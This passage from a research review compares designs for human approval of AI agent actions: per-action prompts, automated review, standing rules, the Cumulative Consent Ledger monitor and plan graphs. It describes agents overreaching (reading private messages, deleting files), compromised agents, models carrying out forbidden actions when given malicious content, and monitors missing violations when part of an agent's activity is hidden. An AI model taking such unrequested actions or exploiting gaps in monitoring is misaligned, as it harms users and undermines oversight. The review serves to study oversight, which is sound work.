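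The design may also have favoured the model. Auto mode has a known weakness in determining whether the user has already permitted a dangerous action, as with the force-push. A command inserted from outside involves no earlier user permission to interpret, so the model only had to detect the danger.

### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

In Yan's experiment, each of 113 people supervised an AI assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The assistant sorted the inbox and calendar in the morning, arranged a trip to the airport in the afternoon and finished the travel plans in the evening. Eleven actions, such as booking a $35 ride, were necessary for these tasks. The other seven were overreach, including buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet and reading private messages. Each approval request described the action in plain language, with the amount, recipient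 or data involved.

Yan compared three ways of handling permission:

- With per-action approval, participants allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- With automated review, a model had decided in advance which actions could run and which needed the participant's approval. It let eight run and passed on ten, including all seven overreach actions.
- With standing rules, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

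The last two rows of the table count only overreach actions that reached a participant as a prompt.

| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
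| The same, without the airport call | 32.4% | 39.8% | 60.7% |

Participants who reviewed every action approved 94.1% of the necessary actions but only 40.3% of the overreach.

The reviewing model sent all seven overreach actions to people for a decision, but people approved almost half of them. Unlike Claude Code's auto mode, the model could not block actions itself. If it had blocked every action it sent to people, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three actions the user needed: booking the airport ride, moving a promotional email to the trash and deleting a duplicate itinerary.

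Reducing the number of prompts did not make people refuse more overreach. People with automated review answered ten prompts and spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with 8 seconds for people who answered 18. They still refused slightly less of the overreach, though the difference could be due to chance. Perhaps some of them assumed the model had already removed anything serious.

After Yan adjusted for the action and its order, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

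### Why standing rules blocked the least

A standing rule settles a decision before the agent acts only if the user sets it to "allow" or "never". Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10.

The 35 people in this group faced 245 overreach actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 appeared as approval prompts. People approved 133 of those, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

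"Ask" was often a sensible choice. For spending, "never" would have blocked the airport ride, while "allow" would have let the assistant buy the lounge pass. The same reasoning doesn't explain the choices about private information, where both actions were overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing useful. Of the 35 participants, 23 chose "ask", and 17 of those 23 then let the assistant read private messages. They couldn't have known when they set the rule that both actions would be overreach, so they may have wanted to keep the option open.

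Some people avoided setting a firm rule even when their own earlier answers supported one. Before the task, everyone judged two examples in each category. In 22 cases, a person in the standing-rules group answered "allow" to both examples or "never" to both, but people set the matching rule in only 11 of those cases.

The many "ask" rules explain why this design was no better than per-action approval. It was worse because participants approved a larger share of the prompts they saw. If they had approved their 199 prompts at the per-action group's rate of 40.3%, about 95 overreach actions would have run, including the 15 that ran automatically. The design would then have blocked 61% of overreach actions, about the same as per-action approval.

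Their approval rate was high partly because people who chose "never" for a category didn't see its prompts, and those left to answer were probably more willing to approve. But this selection can't explain most of the gap with the per-action group. Even if every "never" block is counted as a refusal and every automatic run as an approval, they approved 60% of overreach, 20 percentage points more than the per-action group.

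Yan's study can't show why people with standing rules were less protected. Haste seems unlikely, since they spent about 9 seconds on each prompt, slightly longer than the per-action group. They may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the serious cases and that any action that still reached them was probably acceptable. They probably wouldn't have noticed that they had less protection, because participants in all three conditions reported a strong sense of control.

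Standing rules would have another problem in a real product, where software has to decide which tools spend, send or delete. When Yan had a model classify tools this way, a "never" rule based on its answers would have missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked. The experiment avoided such errors because Yan had checked the category of every action beforehand.

### Unrequested but welcome

One of the seven overreach actions was an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. In the per-action group, 88% approved it, as did 84% of those with automated review and all 31 people with standing rules who saw the prompt. Most people would probably welcome such a call. Excluding it lowers the approval rates for overreach to about 32% in the per-action group, 40% with automated review and 61% with standing rules, so the rate is still highest with standing rules.

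The other six actions may also have been welcome to some people. Someone may knowingly agree to the $12 travel insurance, but Yan still counts that approval as a failure to block overreach, so the ideal blocking rate is probably below 100%.

Participants' earlier answers are a better guide to what they wanted. The standing-rules group received 56 prompts to approve kinds of overreach they had answered "never" to before the task, and they approved 24 (43%). Some may have legitimately changed their minds once they saw the particular case.

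The wording may also have influenced participants. The earlier question described private messages as something "you didn't ask it to touch", whereas the prompt described the action as "Read your private messages", so participants had to work out for themselves that none of the day's tasks required this. That may have been difficult because the assistant was carrying out a series of reasonable steps at the time.

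### Who took part in Yan's study

Yan recruited US residents through UserTesting, a service that pays people to try out websites and apps. Participants received $10 for about 11 minutes. Yan excluded people who worked in the software industry, but engineers and scientists who program in other industries could still take part. People who regularly test products may also be used to clicking through unfamiliar screens. No real money, messages or files were at stake.

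The standing-rules group was small at first, so Yan recruited more people for that condition alone. These recruits were not randomly assigned, but they don't explain the result. Even without them, standing rules blocked 25 points less overreach than per-action approval, though only 16 people in the original sample had standing rules.

If participants were equally likely to be assigned to each condition, group sizes as uneven as 34, 44 and 16 would occur by chance in about one in 600 studies. The split may be uneven because more people gave up on the version with the extra set-up step. If so, the people who finished it may have differed from the other groups, for instance by being more agreeable or patient, and the comparison would be less reliable than the confidence intervals suggest.

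The study had no formal ethics review, because Yan had no access to an institutional review board. Participants gave informed consent, and the simulation didn't touch their real accounts, so the risk to them was probably low. Yan preregistered the outcomes, exclusions and main analyses, which made it harder to choose favourable ones afterwards, but the analysis of why standing rules did badly was exploratory.

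### Why people miss rare problems

In the per-action group, 39% of requests were overreach. A tester who saw Anthropic's dangerous command after 50 ordinary prompts had seen no bad requests before it. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, an effect psychologists have studied most thoroughly in visual search.

To study tasks such as looking for knives in luggage or tumours in mammograms, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed the tool surprisingly often when it was rarely there. According to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, making targets rarer can raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30–40% or more, even when nothing else changes.

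When targets are rare, people might miss more of them because they become worse at recognising them, or because they want stronger evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory calls the first a drop in sensitivity and the second a stricter criterion. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people's criterion became much stricter when targets were rare, but their sensitivity didn't reliably change. The smaller studies tended to find the largest shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias, so the true effect could be smaller.

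Expertise made no reliable difference in the combined data. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) also found that trained screeners missed rare targets. A developer who knows shell commands may likewise miss a rare harmful one.

A stricter criterion for refusing is partly rational when bad requests are rare. When the share of bad requests falls from 7 in 18 to 1 in 100, the odds that any one request is bad fall by a factor of 63. If the harm from each kind of mistake stayed the same, a reviewer should require evidence 63 times as strong before refusing. But refusing a harmless command may waste a minute, while approving a dangerous one may destroy a database, so a reviewer who adjusts only for rarity will approve too many bad requests.

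*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested a task closer to answering an approval prompt than searching a picture for a tool is. Participants handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the messages.

As automation removes more attacks, people become more likely to miss those that remain, which Sawyer and Hancock call the "prevalence paradox". Suppose one agent request in 500 is bad and a model blocks 89% of the bad ones. A person who checked everything the model allowed would see about one bad request in 4,500. People may do better if they check only the requests a model flags, because bad requests are common among them, but participants in Yan's study still approved 46% of the flagged overreach.

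Individual kinds of danger can be rarer still. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. Players looked for 78 illegal items and spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Similarly, a developer may be ready for a command that deletes a folder but miss a rarer one that makes a private folder public.

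Visual-search experiments may exaggerate the problem for agents, because Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, and approval prompts seldom provide this feedback. Without feedback, people sorting items into categories sometimes shift the other way and count more borderline items as belonging to the rare category. Anthropic's testers seem not to have done this, since they refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions got longer.

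### Comparing 13.6% with 59.6%

Yan's participants refused 59.6% of overreaching actions when they reviewed every action, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. The experiments differed in almost every way, including whether participants worked in software, so the rates don't show that people outside software are better reviewers.

| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's per-action group |
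|---|---|---|
| What the prompt showed | A coding command | A plain description of an everyday action |
| What was wrong with the request | It was dangerous | It went beyond the user's task |
| How often this happened | Once per session, often after dozens of prompts | 7 times in 18 |
| What they could lose | Nothing of their own | Nothing real, though they could imagine losing money or privacy |
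| Bad requests refused | 13.6% | 59.6% |
| Harmless requests refused | Not reported | 5.9% |

The missing figure in the last row could change the comparison completely. Signal detection theory measures sensitivity as

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the share of bad requests that people refuse, and *F* is the share of harmless requests they refuse. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and smaller shares become negative. A *d′* of 0 means people can't tell the two kinds of request apart.

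For Yan's group, *z*(59.6%) is 0.24 and *z*(5.9%) is −1.56, so *d′* is about 1.8. For the testers, *z*(13.6%) is −1.10. If they refused 3% of harmless prompts, their *d′* was about 0.8. If they refused only one harmless prompt in 500, their *d′* was also about 1.8, which would mean that they recognised bad requests as well as Yan's group did but were much more reluctant to refuse. People in visual-search experiments are similarly reluctant to report a target when targets are rare.

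These calculations treat each group as if it were one person, so the exact values are only rough. They still show that the published results are compatible with the testers being either much worse reviewers than Yan's participants or equally good ones.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have shown developers and non-technical users the same requests. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that worked correctly, made a silent mistake or caused a visible failure. People readily noticed the visible failures, but they often missed the silent mistakes and remained confident. Some made only general checks, and others misread evidence of the mistake. The study examined how results varied with programming experience, but its tasks involved code, which most non-technical users never review.

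To settle the question, an experiment would recruit both developers and non-technical users and test whether they can read shell commands, because job titles are a poor guide. All participants would review the same actions. Some would be harmful in ways visible only in the command, such as deleting files without using the trash. Others would be recognizable as harmful only to someone who knows the user's affairs, such as sending an email to the wrong cousin.

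Participants would see the actions in one of three forms: exact commands, the same actions described one at a time in plain language, or steps in a plan. Researchers would need the second form to tell whether a difference between plans and commands came from the plain language or from combining many actions into one decision.

Bad actions would also have to be rare. If one action in a hundred were bad, a participant might answer 100 prompts or review ten plans of ten steps each, and would see one bad action either way. A second set of participants could see bad actions as often as Yan's participants did, to measure how much rarity matters. All participants should face penalties for mistakes, perhaps losing part of their payment for approving a bad action and some of their time for refusing a harmless one. The researchers would report how often participants approved bad actions and how often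 they approved harmless ones.

The experiment would need many people because bad actions are rare in it, so each person provides only one answer about a bad action. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 14% to 24%, it would need about 240 people for each combination of group and form, or about 1,400 in total. It would be more useful to test whether plain language helps non-technical users more than it helps developers. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points between those two effects would require about twice as many people.

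A smaller study could answer part of the question sooner. If Anthropic published its dangerous commands and how often its testers refused harmless prompts, other researchers could describe those commands in plain language and show them to people who don't work in software, keeping the dangerous request as rare as it was in Anthropic's test.

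## Experiments on what the approval prompt shows

Anthropic's testers and Yan's participants judged different requests, so comparing their results can't show how much the display mattered. Hossain and colleagues drew requests from one set of scenarios and varied the display, from a short description to an account of how the action came about. Many of the requested actions cause a kind of harm that no prompt about a single action can reveal, however well worded.

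### Why the last step looks harmless

In the invoice example, the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The file contains raw invoice rows, although the user wanted to send only summary totals. An agent that had obeyed the user could have asked to send a file with the same name to the same person. The two prompts would be identical, so even a perfectly attentive reader would have to answer both the same way.

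An extra prompt earlier wouldn't help much, because copying rows into a working file sends nothing to anyone, and an accountant might do it for good reasons. The harm comes from the copy and the email together, which Hossain and colleagues call a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a transfer to a recipient the user has ruled out, is visible in the call itself.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that 15 of 21 production agent systems still ask users to approve individual operations as the agent works.

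### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

Hossain and colleagues designed a display for these cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, on four principles:

- Restate the user's restriction. "Summary totals only" appears exactly as the user wrote it, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
- Show the exact action. The tool, file and recipient come from a separate record of the agent's calls, because the agent's own description may be wrong. If the details change after the review, the system checks again.
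- State the combined effect. A sentence above the buttons explains that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass them to the auditor. The reviewer decides whether that breaks the restriction.
- Link each claim to evidence. The reviewer can open the recorded steps behind the sentence, and gaps in the record appear as gaps.

A program called the monitor keeps the record. Whenever the agent reads, changes or shares a file, the monitor updates a map of which files came from which. If *A*(*f*) is the set of sources from which file *f* may descend, a new file written from inputs 1 to *k* gets at least all of theirs:

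*A*(new) ⊇ *A*(input 1) ∪ … ∪ *A*(input *k*)

Renaming or converting report.csv therefore can't remove the invoice rows from its history. The rule deliberately includes even files that the agent may have read without copying anything from them.

But a file that contains only totals is also built from the raw rows, because the agent has to add them up. The monitor therefore has to check how the agent derived the file as well as what it came from. The on-screen description "Built from raw invoice rows" is also true of both files, so a careful reviewer might refuse the harmless one. "Contains raw invoice rows" would be clearer, if the monitor could establish it.

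Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the action's expected effect with the restriction. It returns "unknown" if the record is incomplete, "violation" if the action would break the restriction, and "allowed" otherwise. For example, if the agent made report.csv with a tool whose activity the monitor can't see, the monitor returns "unknown", because the file may contain only totals but the record doesn't show that the action is safe.

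The ledger can restate only restrictions that the user gave. The photo owner approved removing duplicates but didn't think to forbid deleting different pictures with similar names. Telling him the effect could still help, for example that the agent chose the files by name and never compared the pictures.

### Four displays and 960 decisions

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four displays. They don't say whether the assignment was random. Each person's twelve requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. No participant saw the monitor's verdict. Showing it would have given the ledger group information that the others lacked.

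| Display | What it showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The description and the call's exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Log | The action, the restriction and all steps in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
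| Ledger | The same facts as the log, organised around the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more facts. The evidence that organising those facts helped is much weaker. After adjustment, people with the ledger approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests than people with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the ledger may have helped considerably or not at all. The evidence that it saved time over the log is slightly stronger, with an estimate of 5.4 seconds per decision and an interval of 0.1 to 11.0. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister the study and describe the analyses as exploratory.

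People with the fuller displays also refused more harmless requests, so part of the improvement could be general caution. The sensitivity measure *d′* from the previous section helps to separate caution from a better ability to tell unsafe requests from harmless ones. It was about 1.3 with the conventional prompt and 1.8 with the ledger. If people with the ledger had only become more cautious, with *d′* still at 1.3, they would have approved about 43% of unsafe requests while refusing as many harmless ones as they did. They actually approved 24.2%, so they were probably also better at telling the requests apart.

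The study may exaggerate the value of restating the restriction, which the two shorter displays left out. Participants judged an invented user's task, but real users write their own restrictions and may remember them. The conventional prompt is also a weak baseline for developers, because a coding agent's prompt usually shows the exact command. The 43.3% in the second row is a fairer baseline for them. Hossain and colleagues don't report results separately for people with and without technical skills.

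The ledger group approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations, and the log group approved 29 of 80. But when the violation depended on a chain of steps, each group approved 7 of 30. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a file that has passed through several others, and they suggest adding a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

### When the monitor is wrong

Hossain and colleagues assumed in the study that the sentences on the screen were correct. In a separate test without participants, they gave the monitor 120 harmful and 120 harmless requests. It identified 107 of the harmful requests, returned "unknown" for six and missed seven. It wrongly flagged five of the harmless requests and returned "unknown" for two.

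When the monitor misses a violation, the reviewer sees a tidy display that doesn't mention it. Nobody has yet tested how people respond to that, and Hossain and colleagues call it a necessary next study. By a rough calculation, if reviewers approved all seven missed violations and otherwise behaved as they did in the study, the unsafe approval rate would rise from 24% to 29%. If they also approved the six unknown cases, it would reach 32%, about the same as with the plain log.

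The monitor also depends on a complete record of what the agent does. It detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations with that record, but only 51 when part of the agent's activity was hidden, and 48 without the map of where files came from. Such gaps could easily occur when an agent uses tools from many independent suppliers.

The monitor can also block actions without asking the user. Two small open-weight models, given tasks with malicious content, carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs when every request went through. When the monitor blocked both violations and unknowns, those counts fell to 6 and 7, but each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. When part of the record was missing, blocking every unknown reduced the completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those cases to the user and stating what evidence is missing. That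 seems a better use of the user's time than asking about cases the monitor can decide, provided the user can find the missing evidence.

### What a fuller display costs

Half of the requests in the study were harmful. Harmful requests are rarer in ordinary use, so people using the fuller displays would spend more time for each one they caught. The next table applies the study's rates to 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. The times are approximate because they use the median in place of the average.

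| Display | Bad requests approved | Good requests refused | Time spent deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 5.5 | 83 | 4.5 hours |
| Exact action | 4.3 | 99 | 6.5 hours |
| Log | 3.3 | 124 | 10.7 hours |
| Ledger | 2.4 | 140 | 9.2 hours |

With the ledger, a user stops about three more bad requests than with the conventional prompt, but also spends 4.7 more hours reading and refuses 58 more good requests. That is about an hour and a half of reading and 19 wrong refusals for each additional bad request stopped. This could be worthwhile if the bad request would have leaked a company's customer records, but not if it would have misfiled some notes.

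Nearly all of the extra time and wrong refusals come from harmless requests, so a product should save the full display for actions that could do serious damage. Suppose that only 50 of the 1,000 requests would send data out, spend money or destroy something, and that all ten bad requests are among them. Using the ledger for those 50 would still stop three more bad requests but add only 14 minutes and about two wrong refusals. The figure of 50 is invented, and the saving disappears if the software picks the wrong actions. In the invoice example, the full display belongs at the sending step, although the record behind it has to start much earlier.

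The study's rates may not hold when only one request in a hundred is bad, because people miss more bad requests when they are rare. People might approve more requests of both kinds, in which case they would let through more than 2.4 bad requests with the ledger and stop fewer than 140 good ones. Reserving the display for consequential actions might reduce this problem too, because one in five requests is bad in the 50-request example, which is closer to the conditions Hossain and colleagues tested. The ledger's advantage could also fade as people get used to it over weeks, and the study's sessions lasted only about 20 minutes.

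Showing more on the screen can also distract people from the action itself. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents that operate a screen, and saw each agent's written plan beside its live actions. Eight participants described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly.

### Evidence that is visible but easy to miss

Results from an informal browser game suggest why a log may not be enough for developers either. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure, and about 34% of the commands are threats. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays.

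Players most often missed `npm run analyze`, which runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". They approved it 64.7% of the time, even though the agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that the script sent data to an outside address. They missed the three commands of this kind in 52.5% of cases, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code.

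The result fits the view that people need the connection as well as the facts. But a familiar command name may have misled players by itself, and the game has no version that states the consequence beside the buttons. Players also had nothing real to lose, and some of them found the game through Hacker News, a programmers' forum.

Players also wrongly blocked `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time, when it would only have deleted files that the project could rebuild. Adding "these files can be rebuilt" to the prompt might prevent some of those refusals, and it would also help people who can't read the command.

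No study has properly tested the effect of plain language separately. All of Yan's participants read plain descriptions, so the experiment has no comparison group with technical prompts. Such descriptions are also hard to produce automatically. Yan's software uses a model to label tools by consequence. On 100 unfamiliar tools, chosen to include difficult ones, the model's labels matched human labels for the main action 90% of the time and for the full set of actions 69% of the time. The model used each tool's name, description and list of inputs, but not the arguments of a particular call. It could therefore label a tool as able to delete files, but couldn't identify which files the agent was about to delete.

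### Warnings and explanations

A general warning that something may be wrong is less effective than a statement of what will happen. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised, on tasks such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. Only 8.6% noticed anything unusual when the sole warning was a notice at the start, compared with 20.0% when a reminder appeared beside every answer and 25.0% when an alert interrupted the work because the output was suspicious. These figures come from asking people what they had noticed, so they aren't approval rates.

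The interrupting alert worked best where people could check the output easily. The share who noticed rose from 6.3% to 40% with a cover letter, but only from 7.9% to 15% with travel bookings. This agrees with the maze experiments, in which people caught more errors when checking took less effort. The numbers are shaky, though, because the paper's description of the method gives three groups of about 100, while its results tables give 183, 60 and 60. If the tables are right, only about 20 people saw each task with the alert, so the 40% represents about eight people.

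The same study compared people with IT or coding expertise with other, mostly well-educated users. The experts noticed the attack slightly less often under all three warnings. With the alert, 22.2% of experts noticed it, compared with 26.5% of the others. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox", but gaps of this size could easily be chance. The study found no sign that technical skill protected people. Some participants who missed the attack said the warnings had increased their trust, because a system that warns its users seemed well designed.

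A related risk is that explanations can persuade people to accept unsafe decisions. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) asked people about app permissions, then showed them a model's decision and its reasons. About 49% of those who had disagreed with the model adopted its decision. Help Net Security's *AI vs. you*, which appears to describe the same study, reports that some people came to support an unsafe decision as a result. The ledger's sentence describes an effect without recommending a decision, so it should be less likely to push people towards an answer, though a false description could still mislead them.

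According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, pressing Ctrl+E at some shell prompts shows an explanation of the command and its risk without running it. People have to know about the shortcut and choose to use it. Many may not, given that few Chrome users opened the explanation behind a certificate warning.

### Previews and narrower choices

An explanation written before a command runs can only predict its effects. *Shall We Approve?* uses 102 pairs of tasks to compare showing approvers these predictions with showing them the observed effects. The tasks in each pair have the same request and command, but in one, the tool the command starts destroys a file. Approvers that judged only the text blocked harmful and harmless versions alike. Adding predicted effects reduced the harm but not the wrong refusals. Running the command in an isolated copy and reporting what it did reduced both,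 and the system wrongly blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions.

The approver in these tests was a model, so the results show what information the text lacks but not how people would respond to such a report. A person reading the same text would lack the same information. A trial run could list the pictures the photo owner would lose, much as YoloFS could. Nobody can try out an email this way, but the user can at least read the exact message and attachment before it is sent. *From Control to Foresight* (2026) proposes going further by simulating several possible futures before the user decides. It illustrates the idea with scenarios and reports no experiment.

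Prompts can also change which answers people can give. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) replaces "Allow" and "Always allow" with choices about scope, such as which files the agent may attach and to whom it may send them. The system asks again when a later call goes beyond that scope. The 16 people who tried both designs granted lasting permissions with a limited scope 3.5 times as often as they granted blanket permissions in the ordinary one, and 15 of them preferred the new design. The sample is small, and preferring a design is weak evidence that it is safer. But someone who approves a bad email under a narrow permission has not also approved every later email to any address.

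## Studies of plan graphs and editable plans

The displays in the previous section each covered one action, while a plan covers many, most of which the agent hasn't written yet. Several research teams have tried drawing plans as boxes and arrows or letting people edit them, partly to help users notice a bad step before the agent takes it.

### The case for drawing a plan

*Chopin*, from GitHub's research team GitHub Next, sets out a developer's complaints about plans written as text. Chopin is the team's early prototype of an editor in which colleagues and agents write a plan together. A terminal shows a plan as a long block of static text, and many programs then ask only whether the user accepts it. Someone who objects to one point in a 3,000-word plan has to remember the objection while reading the rest, then put every comment into one chat message. GitHub Next gives the average reading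 speed as 238 words a minute, so reading that plan once would take nearly 13 minutes.

The complaint doesn't apply to every product. Claude Code lets users open a plan in a text editor with a keystroke, and they reject 39% of plans, so plain text doesn't stop people from objecting.

GitHub Next also wants more diagrams, such as data flow diagrams and other drawings that programmers already use. It argues that people can take in many parts of a picture at once but have to read text in sequence. It cites no experiment for this, but points out that vision is hundreds of millions of years older than writing. People still have to learn what boxes and arrows stand for, though. GitHub Next says Chopin is not a product or a finished prototype, and it reports no user tests.

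*Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, by Larkin and Simon (1987), gives a better argument. A diagram can take less work to use than a text with the same information because it places related facts together. The reader searches less and can see some conclusions directly. To find what step 9 depends on, a reader of a text plan may have to look back through the previous eight steps, while a reader of a graph can follow the arrows into that step's box. But this saves work only for someone who knows how to read the diagram.

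Ottensooser and colleagues (2012) tested that condition in *Making sense of business process descriptions* by comparing a standard process diagram with a written description. The written description improved understanding whether or not readers were trained in the diagram's notation, while the diagram helped mainly trained readers. A developer who has used such diagrams for years may therefore gain more from a plan graph than the owner of the family photographs.

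### How a plan graph works

*AIPOM* (Kim, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype that divides a task among several specialised agents, such as one that searches the web and one that writes summaries. A language model drafts a plan from a list of the available agents and what each can do.

Each box, or node, contains a description of one step, the agent assigned to it, the inputs it needs and the outputs it will produce. An arrow, or edge, connects an output of one box to an input of another. If "Delete duplicates" needs the list that "Find duplicates" produces, the arrow between them means that "Find duplicates" must run first. Steps with no path of arrows between them can run in either order or at the same time. The arrows never form a loop, so the steps always have at least one workable order.

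Users can edit the graph directly by adding or removing boxes and arrows, rewording a step, or giving it to another agent. They can also ask for a change in the chat, and the model rewrites the plan. Or they can make part of a change, such as adding an unconnected box, and press a "Help" button to have the model complete it.

Editing a plan directly makes exactly the change the user wants, while the result of asking a model to change it depends on how the model interprets the request. Kim and colleagues compared the two methods without human participants by damaging correct plans for arithmetic problems and having models repair them. On the harder of two problem sets, GPT-4o's repaired plans gave the right answer 52.0% of the time when a detailed request told it to remove a surplus step, and 41.6% when the request was vague. Deleting the step's box directly always worked. Direct editing did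 much worse when the plan lacked a step. When the simulated user added the missing box and left the model to connect it, 11.2% of the plans gave the right answer, compared with 19.6% after a detailed request.

Their example of ordinary use is a job search in Atlanta. The agent proposes three steps: search the web, extract the details and summarise them. The user, Misty, runs the plan and sees only five postings, so she changes the search step to return ten. She then notices a job in Palo Alto and asks in the chat for a step that filters out jobs outside Atlanta.

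Misty found both problems in the results, which AIPOM shows inside the boxes after each step runs. The original graph gave her little reason to expect a job in Palo Alto. She could also run the search again and lose almost nothing, whereas the photo owner can't undo a deletion.

### Whether people find more flaws in a graph

Kim and colleagues ran a pilot study with nine interns, engineers and scientists from an industrial research laboratory. All had graduate degrees and experience with language models. They reviewed plans for 12 school-level maths problems, and every plan contained at least one flaw. Each person commented in writing on four plans shown as text and four shown as graphs, and directly edited another four shown as graphs. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages and the 36 reviews in each condition.

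| Plan | Feedback | Flawed plans accepted | Average time | Right answer after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Written comment | 8 of 36 | 174 s | 29 of 36 |
| Graph | Written comment | 4 of 36 | 150 s | 31 of 36 |
| Graph | Direct edit | 0 of 36 | 155 s | 32 of 36 |

People accepted four flawed plans when they saw a graph, compared with eight when they saw text, and they were quicker. With only nine people, that difference could easily be chance. They accepted no flawed plans when they could edit them, but this may have come from the editing tools instead of better understanding, because having an editor open gives people an obvious reason to change something.

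The pilot also included no good plans, so it measured an unsafe approval rate but no legitimate approval rate. As a result, it can't show whether graphs made people better at telling good plans from bad ones.

The choice of flaws also favoured the graph. The researchers made the plans wrong by adding or removing boxes and arrows, assigning the wrong agent, or changing a step's inputs and outputs, all of which a graph displays. One participant said that missing arrows "are easy to be detected immediately". But a plan can have every box and arrow in place and still delete the wrong photographs.

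### What the boxes leave out

A graph of the photo plan might have three boxes in a row: "List photos", "Find duplicates" and "Delete duplicates". The table compares what the owner needs to know with what he could learn from that graph.

| What the owner needs to know | What he could learn from the graph |
|---|---|
| Which step comes first | The agent finds duplicates before it deletes anything |
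| Whether anyone checks the list | No checking step comes between the two, if he thinks to look for one |
| Whether different files take different routes | Every file on the list goes to deletion, with no branch for doubtful cases |
| What counts as a duplicate | Nothing, unless the agent wrote the rule in the box |
| How far the deletion reaches | Perhaps the folder's name, but not that the folder syncs to relatives' devices |
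| Whether he can get a picture back | Nothing, because "Delete" looks the same with or without a trash folder |

A missing arrow is easier to notice than a missing step. A box with no arrow leading into it looks odd to almost anyone, but a missing step leaves no gap in the drawing because arrows still connect the remaining steps. To notice that the photo plan lacks a check, the owner has to know that a careful plan would include one.

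The graph may also make the word "duplicates" look more reliable than it should. The word names the output of one step and then the input to the deletion. The arrow between them shows only that one step passes a list to the next, but a reader could easily think somebody has confirmed what is on the list.

An agent could write "same file name followed by (1)" inside the box. That would help the owner considerably, but the same words would help him in a text plan. The agent would also have to recognise that the rule was worth mentioning.

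In AIPOM's automated test, plans with the correct graph often gave the wrong answer. When GPT-4o restored a missing step from a detailed request on the harder problems, 95.2% of the repaired plans had the same structure and assigned agents as the correct plan, but only 19.6% gave the right answer. Someone who checked only the boxes, arrows and agent names would have approved nearly all of these plans. The problem was probably in the details of the restored step, such as its instruction or inputs, because plans in which the model had restored a missing arrow gave the right answer 81.2% of the time. The agents may also have made some of the mistakes while carrying out a sound plan.

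Text is poor at showing that two steps depend on the same earlier result, so a graph should help most with a long plan that has many dependencies. The photo plan has three steps in a line, so drawing it saves the owner almost no work. A flowchart can even be a hindrance. In the comparison of finished tasks described under traces and audit trails, flowcharts did worst at revealing errors.

### More ways to edit

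AIPOM's successor, AMBIPOM, has more editing tools. Users can select part of the graph and comment on that part alone, merge several boxes into one, or split a box in two, with or without the model's help. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared AMBIPOM with a basic version that had only direct edits and comments on the whole plan. All 13 participants worked at an industrial research laboratory and used language models at least daily.

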